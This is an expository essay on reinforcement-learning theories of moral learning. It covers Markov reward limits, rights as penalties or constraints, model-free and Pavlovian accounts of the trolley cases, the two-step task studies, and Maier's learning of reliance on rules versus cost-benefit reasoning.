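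Some of the fairness may also come from the other players. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) describes a model of a responder who compares each offer with the one they expected. An agent that played against such responders for money would learn to meet their expectations, so it would learn to make unfair offers to responders who were used to them.

*AMULED* gives a starker example, in which an agent that has to fetch milk as fast as possible ignores the babies on its way. Its behaviour changes once it also receives +1 for passing a crying baby and −1 for passing a sleeping one. This works well in such a simple setting, but in more complex tasks it is hard to decide how large the added rewards should be. People have no designer to set these rewards for them, which is a problem for the idea that they learn from their own verdicts.

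### The circularity objection

Suppose Nora flatters Tom, then judges that she did wrong, and a modeller scores this judgment as −1. The update rule then lowers the value of flattery, and also of lying in general if she classes the flattery as a lie. So the model explains how her judgment of one action affects choices she has never judged.

However, the modeller supplied the −1. Nora could arrive at that score only if she could already tell that the flattery was wrong. She may have learned this from earlier verdicts, say on a lie she told at school, but those verdicts were inputs too and need the same explanation. If we keep going back through her life, we must eventually reach either a score that is not a moral verdict or a capacity for moral verdicts that she had before the learning began. The update rule explains neither, because it describes only how Nora's verdicts change her conduct,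 not how she became able to make them.

The best reply is to accept this and argue that the model still explains something worth knowing, because it is often easier to judge a result than to know how to bring it about. A beginner at chess can recognise checkmate long before she can force it, so she can learn strategy from her wins and losses without any circularity. Similarly, Nora may see that an evening turned out badly for Tom without having known that flattery leads to such evenings. She learns a new way of acting by judging outcomes, which she could already do. The reply is weaker when she judges the action itself. If Nora condemns the lie simply for being a lie, she already knows what she is supposed to be learning.

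The first scores may well come from reactions that are not verdicts. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* suggests that people may be predisposed to learn to avoid harmful actions, much as they are to learn to fear snakes and spiders. Experience can then change the scores. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, people who watched others react to pain with much or little empathy became more or less empathetic themselves. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* makes a similar case about people's dislike of unequal shares.

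Others think that more of the capacity is innate. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* discusses the hypothesis of a Universal Moral Grammar, which would equip children to analyse actions by their intentions and outcomes, much as an innate grammar would equip them to learn a language. If the hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning describes only what people build on this foundation. If it is wrong, researchers still have to explain how a child who minds another person's pain comes to judge that causing it is wrong. Feeling and judgment can conflict, as they did for Huck, who cared very much what happened to Jim but still condemned himself for helping him.

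### A promise and the present

Even a learner who has all the verdicts she needs must turn them into rewards. In the standard theory, a reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Such a reward is called *Markov*, after the mathematician Andrey Markov. But many duties depend on the past.

On Saturday morning the proofs of Tom's novel are on Nora's desk, and a friend offers her a day in the hills. In one history, she promised Tom on Wednesday that she would read the proofs this weekend, and in the other, she promised nothing and he sent them hoping she might read them. Tom has forgotten their conversation, so he isn't counting on her in either history, which keeps the present exactly the same in both. Nora scores the hills at +2 and reading at +1.

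If her state includes only what is in front of her on Saturday, it is the same whether or not she promised. A Markov reward then has to give the same scores in both cases, so she goes to the hills either way. The modeller could raise reading's score to 3, but then she would stay at home even if she had promised nothing. Most of us think the promise should make the difference.

The obvious fix is to record the promise in the state. When the state includes a promise, going to the hills is worth 3 less to Nora, or −1, so she reads the proofs. When it doesn't, she goes to the hills. This is easy for one promise, but Tom may have released her from it, or got it out of her by lying about his deadline, and each such possibility needs another entry in the state. A state that recorded everything would contain Nora's entire history, so she would never be in the same state twice and could not learn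 the value of an action by repeating it there. The modeller therefore has to decide beforehand which facts about the past matter, which is a large part of what we would want to learn from a theory of promising.

### What the theorems prove

Abel and colleagues investigated what a Markov reward can express. They imagined a designer who wants an agent to behave in a certain way and can choose any reward function for it. The designer can specify the desired behavior as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of possible courses of events. They proved that each of these three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward function captures.

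One of their examples has the structure of taking turns. A father has one treat to give away on Monday and another on Tuesday. He may start with either of his children, Ada or Ben, but each must get one. Suppose the state records only the day. Let A₁ and A₂ be the rewards for giving Ada the treat on Monday and on Tuesday, and B₁ and B₂ the same for Ben. Both fair plans should be best, so A₁ + B₂ and B₁ + A₂ must both equal M, the highest total that any plan can reach. All four rewards therefore add up to 2M. The two unfair plans, A₁ + A₂ and B₁ + B₂, use the same four rewards, so their totals also add up to 2M. Since neither total can be more than M, each must be exactly M. Any reward that makes both fair plans best therefore makes giving both treats to one child just as good. The problem disappears if the state on Tuesday also records who got Monday's treat.

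Abel and colleagues also found such failures when they drew sets of acceptable policies at random instead of contriving them. They used small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward could express some of the sets. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They supply efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function if one exists and report if none does. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single function works in all of them.

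*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov reward can make a given set of policies the only optimal ones if and only if the set can be defined by listing the permitted actions for each state and including every policy that keeps to the lists. No such reward can therefore make choosing at random the only optimal policy. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. She may think she ought to give each of them an even chance, but any Markov reward that makes this optimal makes it equally optimal always to pick the patient on the left. A reward can favour the even chance only if "toss a coin" is treated as a separate action with its own reward.

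In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. They state five axioms for preferences between whole histories and between lotteries over histories. *Completeness* requires that a person can compare any two options, either preferring one or finding them equally good. *Transitivity* rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Independence* requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that yields A or C to one that yields B or C with the same odds. *Continuity* requires that if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. These four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theory of rational choice.

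The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, applies when the same event comes before either of two possible futures. It allows the event to multiply the difference in value between the futures by a factor γ from 0 to 1, so the event may shrink or eliminate the difference but not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward, together with a discount factor that may vary with what happens, can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms. They also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

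Nora's promise violates the fifth axiom. Without the promise, reading is worth 1 less to her than the hills, but after the promise it is worth 2 more. The factor would therefore have to be −2, which the axiom forbids. Bowling and colleagues say the turn-taking example violates the same axiom. If preferences satisfy only the other four axioms, a reward function still exists, but the reward for an event may depend on everything that came before it, and a learner with limited memory may be unable to compute it. A single number can therefore express a promise if the learner remembers it.

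Moral preferences may also violate completeness. Some people may be unable to rank a just outcome against a merciful one, which is different from finding the two equally good. A reward cannot represent this inability because rewards are numbers, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

### Rights and penalties

Suppose a modeller uses a penalty of −100 for each person framed to represent innocent people's right not to be framed. A police chief knows that unless she frames one innocent man today, she will give in to pressure next month and frame two others. If we ignore discounting, she should frame the man today to maximize reward, since −100 is better than −200. Raising the penalty to a million doesn't change this, because framing two people still incurs twice the penalty of framing one. She should also frame him if this would end a riot and the modeller gives peace a reward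 larger than the penalty.

Many people think of a right as a constraint. On this view, she may not frame the man, whatever that would prevent. A reinforcement-learning model can represent this by removing the action from the set of options, as with the person who never thinks of beef as food. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* cites evidence that people leave harmful actions out of the options they consider by default.

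Adding an infinite penalty to the reward would not achieve the same result. Almost everything a police chief does carries some small chance of violating someone's rights, and even a small chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. Nearly all her options would come out equally bad, and the model could no longer guide her choice.

A police chief who refuses to accept any chance of framing an innocent man violates the continuity axiom. She prefers an ordinary day's work to any gamble that includes framing him, however good the other prize. Bowling and colleagues mention that the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and represented preferences by several numbers instead of one. The police chief could compare options by one number for rights violations and use a second number, for everything else, only to break ties. But if almost every option carries some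 slight risk of a violation, exact ties will be rare and she will hardly ever use the second number.

Engineers often use a milder kind of constraint, maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another within a limit. Suppose a demolition contractor may impose at most a 1% risk of injuring a passer-by. Her fast method earns a reward of 3 but carries a 2% risk, and her slow method earns 1 and carries no risk, so she must use the slow one. If a coin toss will first decide whether the job goes ahead, a plan to use the fast method carries an overall risk of only 1%, so it is allowed. Its average reward is 1.5, against 0.5 for the slow method, so she now prefers the fast one. Mixing both options with the same chance of doing nothing has reversed her preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind.

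The contractor's constraint seems flawed, because if the job goes ahead, she will impose the risk that the limit was meant to rule out. An absolute refusal doesn't have this flaw, and someone who won't frame an innocent man at any odds is less obviously irrational. A defender of rights may well conclude that moral preferences shouldn't be required to be continuous.

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) keeps the penalty but changes what it applies to. In its example, Albert can camp at a safe site, worth 10, or at a site that is easier to reach, worth 20, where his campfire will burn down the forest. A burnt forest subtracts 100. But a pyromaniac will burn the forest down even if Albert doesn't. Albert therefore gets −90 at the safe site and −80 at the unsafe one, so a learner who maximises reward will choose the unsafe site.

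Herlau penalises the agent only for harm it is to blame for causing. Albert's campfire counts as a cause of the fire, even though the forest would have burned anyway, because the campfire would have made a difference if the pyromaniac had done nothing. The degree of blame depends on how much sooner the harm came than it would have under the action that delayed it longest. With full blame for his own fire and none for the pyromaniac's, Albert gets 10 at the safe site and −80 at the unsafe one. In Herlau's simulation, the agent learned to avoid causing the fire.

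The designer has to supply the diagram of what can cause what and the principle that people are to blame only for what they cause. A large enough benefit can also outweigh the penalty. If the unsafe site were worth 120 to Albert, he would camp there, burn down the forest and take the full blame, because he would still end up with 20 instead of 10.

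## Aversion to actions and concern for consequences

Herlau's Albert avoids starting a fire because a designer built a penalty for blame into the reward. In 2013 Cushman and Crockett each proposed that people can learn to avoid certain harmful acts without such a penalty, because similar acts have had bad results in the past. Both used the idea to explain a well-known puzzle.

A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the *side-track* case, you can flip a switch that diverts the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one man. In the *push* case, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Either action kills one man and saves five. Most people would flip the switch, but *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) cites research in which about 90% of people think it wrong to push.

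Cushman distinguished between the value people place on an action itself and the value they place on its expected outcome. Cushman preferred this distinction to an influential explanation in which reasoning leads people to favour saving more lives while emotion makes them averse to pushing. Reasoning needs values too, since knowing that five is more than one wouldn't move anyone who didn't care whether people lived. And a feeling that responds to pushing someone but not to flipping a switch must depend on detailed information about what the agent is doing.

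### Why pushing seems worse than flipping a switch

Suppose Maya is standing on the footbridge. Her model-based evaluation uses the facts of the story, so if she values every life equally, acting is worth four lives more than doing nothing, whether she pushes the man or flips a switch. This explains why even people who refuse to push usually feel some inclination to push.

Her model-free evaluation depends on what happened when she pushed people in the past, not on the details of the story. As a child she pushed other children, who cried, and a teacher scolded her. Each time, the stored value of pushing someone fell. Flipping switches mostly turned on lights, so the stored value of that action did not fall in the same way. Her two evaluations therefore conflict in the push case, but in the side-track case her model-free evaluation gives her little reason not to save the larger number of people.

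Each stored value is for an action in a particular state. Swinging a hammer can therefore have a positive value when the target is a nail and a negative value when the target is a shin, even though the arm moves the same way.

Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge or shot anyone, so most can't have learned their aversion to these acts by doing them. Cushman replies that the stored value may belong to a more general action, such as "pushing a person", and that people can also acquire stored values by watching others or being told what happens. Crockett adds that they can learn from imagination. Maya could use her world model to picture an act and its results, then use the imagined results to update the stored value. If so, a new belief could gradually change an aversion she already has.

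Cushman uses the same idea to explain why most people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote. Stored values attach much more readily to actions than to doing nothing, so condemning a harmful omission takes more thought. In a brain-imaging study by Cushman and others, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly showed more activity in a network involved in deliberate control. The researchers found no such relationship for harmful actions.

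### Crockett's reflex system

Unlike diverting the trolley, pushing the man involves bodily contact and uses his death to save the others. Crockett separates these two differences with a *trapdoor* case, in which a switch drops the man from the footbridge onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. People accept this less readily than diverting the trolley but more readily than pushing the man, so both differences seem to matter.

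Cushman explains why means matter by treating the choice of a subgoal as an action with its own stored value. Someone who often makes coffee learns that "get milk" is a good subgoal. The subgoal "harm a person" has usually led to tears and punishment. The trapdoor plan includes this subgoal because the trolley stops only if it hits the man, whereas the side-track plan needs only "divert the trolley".

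Crockett relies instead on a *Pavlovian* system, which makes people automatically approach promising things and withdraw from threatening ones. People can learn what is threatening, but the withdrawal itself is fixed, like a reflex. It can take the form of holding still, which is generally sensible when some available actions might lead to something bad. Pushing a man brings the screams and blood closer than opening a trapdoor does, so it should provoke a stronger response.

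This reflex may also interrupt people as they think an action through. Working out the consequences is like following the branches of a tree, and people tend to stop when a branch leads to something awful. Researchers who study planning call this *pruning*, and Crockett applies it to the trolley cases. In the side-track case, the man's death and the rescue of the five lie on separate branches, so Maya can neglect the death and still count the rescue. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so she neglects both.

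Suppose saving the five is worth +5, the death is worth −1, and pruning reduces the weight of everything on the affected branch to a fifth of normal. Diverting the trolley is then worth 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.8, but opening the trapdoor is worth 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8. Crockett adds the values from all three systems and converts the total into a probability with softmax. The table does this with invented numbers, setting the value of doing nothing to 0 and β to 0.5.

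| | Side track | Trapdoor | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based value after pruning | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model-free value of the act | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Pavlovian pull towards holding still | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 4.3 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| Probability of acting | 90% | 54% | 21% |

These numbers put the three cases in the right order, but other numbers would give a different order, so the theory needs independent evidence for each row. Crockett points out that people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex are less opposed to pushing, and that stress and a drug that raises serotonin both increase opposition to such harms. But Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) note in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* that the drug had this effect only in people who were already high in empathy, so it may instead have made them mind the victim's suffering more.

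### Stress before a pretend stabbing

If actions carry their own values, a violent act should repel people even when they know nobody will suffer. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this with 108 volunteers in *Simulating Murder* (2012). One group had to hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), fire a replica gun in his face, draw a rubber knife across his throat, smash a rubber hand with a rock and smack a lifelike baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone else do these things. A third group made similar movements for harmless purposes, such as slicing a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

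The researchers measured how strongly the volunteers' blood vessels resisted blood flow, because this resistance increases under threat. As they waited for an act to begin, resistance rose by an average of 75 units in those about to perform a pretend harm, 34 in those about to watch one and 29 in the harmless group. The gap existed even before the first act. If the stress had come only from imagining the victim's pain, those about to watch should have reacted as strongly as those about to act.

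But watchers reported about as much negative feeling afterwards as performers did, and the researchers excluded 33 people from the physiological analysis, mainly because of faulty equipment and errors. A volunteer about to pull the trigger may also imagine the wound more vividly than a bystander. More importantly for a theory of learning, the experiment shows that people have such aversions but not how they acquired them. The stress could have come from bad experiences or from an innate reluctance to attack.

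Volunteers with stronger stress responses were less willing to accept harming one person to save several (a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people). However, in a companion study, people's stress responses while counting backwards in sevens predicted almost as well how acceptable they found pushing someone off a sinking lifeboat (−0.31). The measure may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to stress. In that study, it predicted how people rated the push on a seven-point scale, but not whether they answered yes or no when asked if it was acceptable.

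### Minding the act and minding the suffering

Miller and colleagues tried to separate the two aversions with questionnaires. Some items described violent acts without victims, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife. Others described suffering that the respondent only witnesses, such as someone stepping on broken glass. A third set described ordinary annoyances like a power cut. Respondents rated how much each would upset them, then judged how wrong it was for someone to harm one person to save several.

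Among 330 people, aversion to acts and aversion to suffering predicted condemnation about equally well, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.34. But respondents had just rated how upsetting they would find it to fire a gun, which might have affected how they judged dilemmas involving one. The researchers therefore gave the questionnaire to 93 people who had judged similar dilemmas two to three years earlier. Aversion to acts still predicted their judgments, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation for suffering fell to 0.18, and to almost nothing after controlling for aversion to acts. A further experiment hid the key questions among unrelated ones and tested each aversion in a separate group of 73 people. The correlations were 0.49 for acts and 0.15 for suffering.

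These results don't show that people care little about victims. The injuries on the questionnaire were less extreme than the acts, because nearly everyone had found injuries of matching severity as upsetting as the scale allowed. A standard measure of empathic concern also predicted condemnation in the study with the long delay, although respondents had completed that measure in the same session as the dilemmas. The last of the five experiments varied how repellent an act was and how much suffering it caused, and both made large, independent contributions to how wrong people judged the act to be.

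Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that we condemn what others do partly because we would hate to do it ourselves. The correlations fit this, but Ayars suggests another explanation. A deep commitment to the rule "do not harm" might cause someone both to condemn the push and to dislike anything that resembles breaking the rule, including a stage stabbing.

### The two-step task

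In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Patricia Lockwood and three colleagues, including Crockett, observed learning as it happened. They used a *two-step task*, which is meant to show whether someone chooses by stored values or by a world model.

A participant first chooses between two pictures, say a circle and a square. The circle leads to a blue zone about 70% of the time and to a yellow zone otherwise, while the square usually leads to the yellow zone. In each zone she chooses between two more pictures, and then someone may get a painful electric shock. The chance of a shock from each of these later pictures drifts throughout the experiment, so she has to keep learning.

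Trials on which the first choice leads to the less usual zone help distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose a participant picks the circle, lands in yellow and causes a shock. A model-free learner associates the bad result with the circle and switches to the square. A model-based learner concludes that the yellow zone has become dangerous and picks the circle again, because the square usually leads to yellow. The table shows which picture each learner favours next, other things being equal.

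| Result of choosing the circle | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual zone, no shock | Circle | Circle |
| Usual zone, shock | Square | Square |
| Unusual zone, no shock | Circle | Square |
| Unusual zone, shock | Square | Circle |

The final analysis covered 36 people, each of whom made 136 first-step choices for themselves and 136 for a stranger. The researchers told participants that they would actually receive a tenth of the shocks they accumulated for themselves, and that the stranger would receive a tenth of those accumulated for the stranger. Each participant and the stranger only waved to each other from either side of a door, wearing gloves, so the participant knew that someone was there but not who it was.

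Participants used a mixture of the two strategies, which the fitted model represents as

Q = ωQ(model-based) + (1 − ω)Q(model-free)

where ω is the weight on the model-based value. It averaged 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger. Suppose that after an unusual transition the model-based value favours the circle by 0.2 and the model-free value favours the square by 0.2. The net preference for the circle is 0.55 × 0.2 − 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.02 when she chooses for herself, and −0.02 when she chooses for the stranger. With β at 3, the chance that she picks the circle falls from 51.5% to 48.5%. The effect is statistically reliable, but on any single choice it is slight.

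It came mainly from what people did after a shock. They were more likely to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt themselves, whichever zone it had led to. After a shock-free trial, they showed no such difference. This counts against the idea that they simply made less effort for the stranger, since lower effort should have affected both kinds of trial. In simulations, purely model-free and purely model-based learners caused about the same number of shocks, so neither strategy had a practical advantage.

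Participants also answered questions about morality, and those who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several tended to be more model-free when choosing for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37), as Cushman and Crockett would predict. A second result fits the theory less well. Participants judged 23 violent acts that varied in how repellent they were to perform and how much suffering they caused. Those who switched more after hurting the stranger based their judgments more on the suffering, and the researchers found no reliable link with how repellent the acts were. Lockwood's team points out that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes, so someone who minds others' pain should learn more from it. That is reasonable, but then switching pictures after a shock may have little to do with a lifelong aversion to pushing people.

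### Ayars's objections

Ayars doubts that a negative stored value is enough to make anyone judge an act wrong. If an armed robber threatened to shoot the customers at the café Sam visits every morning, the prediction error would be enormous, and Sam might never want to enter a café again. But he wouldn't think that people who drink coffee there are doing wrong. The volunteers who pretended to slit a man's throat with a rubber knife presumably didn't think they had done wrong either, however stressed they were.

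One might reply that the volunteers knew their acts were harmless. Ayars answers that if a satisfactory outcome could cancel the aversion, saving five people should make pushing the man acceptable too. But the two cases aren't quite parallel, because the pretend stabbing hurts nobody, but the man on the footbridge dies. Maya's concern for outcomes gives her a reason to condemn the push, even if it favours pushing on balance. This reply doesn't help with Sam, who could picture himself in the café, feel sick with fear and still see nothing wrong with going there.

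Ayars suggests a compromise in which a person condemns an act when she recognises that it breaks a rule, and a learned aversion gives the rule emotional force. Cushman moved in this direction in 2015, combining a habitual system with moral rules that people learn from others. Adding such rules gives up much of the original theory's appeal, which came from doing without them. In *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition*, Haas (2019) resists the idea that people infer moral judgments from rules. On this view, general-purpose valuation can explain why people take account of consequences and personal harm, but this account would still need to explain what distinguishes Sam's dread from a moral judgment.

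Another objection is that if people condemn the push because pushing has gone badly for them, those with different childhoods should judge it differently. Boys push and hit more than girls and see more violence on screen, but in a study of 8,778 people that Ayars cites, men were only slightly more willing than women to accept such harms. Even this small difference is the opposite of what Ayars expected, which was that more experience of violence would make people more disapproving. Judgments also hardly differ between cultures and levels of education, and children condemn the push by the age of three.

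Ayars considers the reply that very little experience may be enough, and the update rule shows how this could work. If every push has a value of −1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the stored value is −0.89 after ten pushes and almost exactly −1 after thirty. A sheltered childhood and a rough one would then leave nearly the same aversion. How the pushes ended should matter more. If boys' pushing often ends in laughter, boys could become less averse to pushing, which would fit the small difference between men and women. But unless someone measures these histories, the theory can accommodate a difference in either direction. If the aversion turned out to be innate, learning would not explain it.

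A related prediction is that typical ways of hurting people should repel us more than unusual ones. Miller and colleagues describe unpublished work by Dillon and Cushman in which people's blood pressure rose more when they considered pulling the trigger of a pretend gun by hand than with a string. But Ayars cites a finding that people object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole, an unusual way of hurting someone, as by hand. The string experiment measured bodily reactions and the pole experiment moral judgments, so both results could be right if the reactions have only a limited effect on the judgments.

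Ayars's last objection is about intention. Cushman compares the history of "harm a person" with that of "divert a trolley", but someone who diverts the trolley also knows that it will kill a man. The relevant comparison is between harming someone intentionally and harming them as a foreseen side effect. Cushman's theory can explain why people judge these differently only if stored values ignore side effects or if intended harm has led to worse results in the past.

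Ayars finds little support for either assumption. In experiments by Cushman and Morris, people learned to value a goal, such as reaching a blue screen, as well as the key that usually led to it. But they both intended and foresaw reaching the blue screen, so the experiments can't show whether they came to value it as an intended outcome or as a foreseen one. As for past results, a death is equally bad for the victim whether or not the killer intended it. Intended harm might bring more punishment, but adults also scold a child who grabs a toy from a shelf knowing that everything else will fall off and break. Children rarely have a reason as good as saving five lives for causing harm they foresee.

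Crockett's theory largely avoids this objection. Pruning depends on whether the rescue comes after the death in Maya's plan, so the theory works even if intended and foreseen harms have the same history. It does assume that people prune their thoughts about strangers' deaths. Earlier research on planning found that people prune even when this makes them miss rewards that come after a bad outcome, but Crockett's extension of the idea to moral dilemmas still needs separate evidence.

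### Model-based learners who look model-free

In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged the standard interpretation of results from the two-step task. They showed that people who rely entirely on a world model can appear partly model-free if they misunderstand the task, and they found signs that many participants do. When they gave people more detailed instructions, the apparent model-free influence almost disappeared.

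A participant might misunderstand the task by treating an unusual transition as a glitch and learning little from what follows. Suppose she starts with a value of 0 for both zones and scores a shock as −1 and no shock as +1. Her learning rate is 0.5 after a usual transition and 0.1 after an unusual one. She values the circle at 0.7 times the value of the blue zone plus 0.3 times that of the yellow zone, and the square with these weights swapped. The circle's advantage over the square is therefore 0.4 times the difference in value between the blue and yellow zones.

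She picks the circle. If it leads to blue without a shock, blue's value rises to 0.5 and the circle's advantage to 0.2. If it leads to yellow without a shock, yellow's value rises only to 0.1 and the circle's advantage becomes −0.04. Averaged over the two transitions, the circle's advantage is 0.08 after a trial without a shock and −0.08 after a trial with one. She therefore tends to repeat a choice after a good outcome and drop it after a bad one, whatever the transition. Researchers take this pattern as the mark of model-free learning, but she shows it without having stored any value for the circle. Had she learned equally from both transitions, the average effect would have been zero.

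Lockwood's result could therefore mean that people form different beliefs about the task when someone else is at risk. A participant who has just hurt a stranger might suspect that the circle is unlucky for him. Lockwood's team checked whether the model fitted choices for the stranger less well than choices for oneself and found no difference, but a wrong model can fit both equally well. They accept that participants may have used a slightly more complex method than pure model-free learning. Repeating the experiment with the more detailed instructions would test this. If the difference between self and stranger remained but the model-free pattern vanished, people would still be treating harm to others differently, though not by relying more on stored values. Researchers who have since adapted the task to moral dilemmas face the same problem.

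The challenge doesn't affect the evidence from the pretend stabbings or the questionnaires, because those studies didn't use the task. But they didn't show that learning produced the aversions.

### Habits without stored values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits need no stored values at all. In their model, an action becomes habitual simply because a person keeps taking it:

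H ← H + α(a − H)

H is the strength of the habit, and a is 1 if the person takes the action and 0 otherwise. The equation has the same form as the update rule for values but contains no reward.

Cushman and colleagues point out that an official who signs orders to torture prisoners may feel no aversion, because signing one's name lacks the features that make violence repellent. If habits depend on repetition alone and α is 0.1, the strength of his habit rises from 0 to 0.65 after ten signatures, whether or not the prisoners' families plead with him. If the habit instead depends on a stored value, that value would fall each time he saw their distress. The models therefore differ on whether confronting him with the victims would weaken his habit directly. In the repetition model, the confrontation would have to work through his deliberate choices until he got used to refusing.

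Repetition could explain much everyday decency, such as returning extra change without thinking. It explains less about the footbridge case. A habit's strength can't fall below 0, which is also the strength of an action someone has never considered. A strength of 0 might make Maya slow to push, but it wouldn't make the idea upset her, or explain why the volunteers' blood vessels tightened before a pretend stabbing. If stored values don't produce these reactions, Crockett's Pavlovian system is the obvious candidate.

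Repetition alone can't explain Lockwood's result either, because participants changed their choices after causing pain. The fitted model already allowed for a tendency to repeat earlier choices, and the version that best explained the data made this tendency equally strong for self and stranger. But the psychologist Anne Collins has more recently argued that short-term memory and habits that don't depend on outcomes can together produce much of the learning that researchers had attributed to stored values. So a participant might just remember that the circle hurt the stranger last time and try the square. If hurting someone else is especially memorable, she would do this more often for the stranger than for herself.

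### Why Haas counts at least three systems

Haas argues that moral cognition depends on at least three decision-making systems, and that we need to study how they interact. On this view, a habitual system supplemented by moral rules is not enough to explain ordinary moral experience or to predict people's routine failures to act well.

Animal experiments show why a reflex system differs from stored values. Pigeons that have seen a key light up before food arrives will keep pecking at the lit key even when every peck cancels the food. If they had only learned the value of pecking from its results, they should stop. Reflexes may interfere with people's actions in a similar way. Suppose a man sees a badly hurt cyclist in the road. He knows how to stop the bleeding, wants her to live and has always been thanked for helping people. Both his world model and his stored values favour going to her,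 but the sight of blood makes him hesitate. Someone who knew only about those two systems might mistake his hesitation for indifference.

Even if habits come from repetition rather than stored values, a theory could still combine them with reflexes and model-based evaluation. But each added system makes it easier to fit a result after the fact, so such a theory needs to specify when its systems would produce different behavior. Crockett's reflex, for instance, should make people hold still under threat even when holding still causes the harm. To test this, an experimenter could have people learn to spare a stranger a shock by pressing a button in some trials and by not pressing it in others. With equal practice and equal stakes, pressing should be harder to learn.

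## Learning when to follow rules and when to weigh consequences

Maya wants to save five people but recoils from pushing a man to do it. In such conflicts, some people usually follow a moral rule, while others usually weigh the consequences. Maier and colleagues propose in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* that people learn which to do from how their earlier decisions turned out. They call this *metacognitive moral learning* because the outcome changes how much a person relies on a way of deciding, not only how she feels about one type of action.

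Suppose Nora praises Tom's novel because she thinks a kind lie will do more good than harm. Tom finds out she lied and is hurt. If she learns only about actions, she becomes warier of flattery, or of lying in general. If she learns about decision strategies, she also becomes warier of weighing good and bad effects when a moral rule applies. She may then refuse to break a promise for the greater good, even though breaking a promise has never gone badly for her.

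### Two models of learning about strategies

Maier and colleagues built model-free and model-based versions of this idea. The model-free version stores one value for cost-benefit reasoning and another for following moral rules. After each decision, the person rates the outcome from −100 to 100, and the rating divided by 100 is the reward. The usual update rule then changes only the value of the strategy she used.

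Suppose both values start at 0, Nora's learning rate is 0.2 and she rates Tom's discovery at −80. The prediction error is −0.8, so the value of cost-benefit reasoning falls to −0.16. Under softmax with β = 3, her chance of using it in her next dilemma drops from 50% to about 38%, whether or not that dilemma involves lying.

In the model-based version, Nora estimates how likely each strategy is to produce a good outcome. Her belief about that probability is represented by a *beta distribution*, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an average of *a* / (*a* + *b*). She might start with *a* and *b* both at 2, as if she had already seen two good and two bad outcomes of cost-benefit reasoning. Each good outcome adds 1 to *a* and each bad one adds 1 to *b*. When Tom finds out, *b* rises to 3, and her estimate that cost-benefit reasoning will turn out well falls from 50% to 40%. With β at 3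 again, she now uses it about 43% of the time. If she had started with both parameters at 10, Tom's finding out would have lowered her estimate only to about 48%.

This second model ignores how bad an outcome was, so a moment's embarrassment counts as much as a drowning. It also learns less from each new outcome, so another bad evening would lower the estimate from 40% only to 33%. Otherwise the two models are more alike than their names suggest. If we score good outcomes as 1 and bad ones as 0, the ordinary update rule gives exactly the same estimates with a learning rate of 1/5 for the first evening and 1/6 for the second. The model-based version doesn't represent the reason a strategy failed, such as Nora's sister telling Tom what she really thought. A good fit to people's choices is therefore weak evidence that they were reasoning about causes.

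### Thirteen dilemmas with endings

Psychologists who study moral dilemmas rarely tell participants what happens after they choose. Maier and colleagues did so in four online experiments with 2,328 participants, nearly all in Britain. Each participant faced 13 different dilemmas adapted from historical events, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In every dilemma, a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other. The researchers used a simple form of cost-benefit reasoning, which involves counting the people affected by the most obvious outcomes and considering how likely those outcomes are.

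One dilemma takes place in 1987 on a sinking ferry. A man frozen by fear or cold is blocking a rope ladder, and the people below him will probably drown unless the participant pushes him off. The ending depends on her choice and her randomly assigned group. In the *cost-benefit group*, everyone else escapes if she pushes him, and they all die if she doesn't. In the *rule group*, if she leaves him alone, he tries to move and falls into the water, which clears the way for the others. If she pushes him, his foot catches the ladder and brings it down, and everyone dies. The man dies in all four endings.

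Options favoured by cost-benefit reasoning always turned out well overall in the cost-benefit group and badly in the rule group, and the reverse was true of options favoured by rules. To keep participants from simply learning that acting, or doing nothing, leads to good outcomes, the researchers varied which kind of reasoning favoured acting. Cost-benefit reasoning favoured it in eight dilemmas, and a rule favoured it in five, such as one about whether to resign from a laboratory that experiments on animals.

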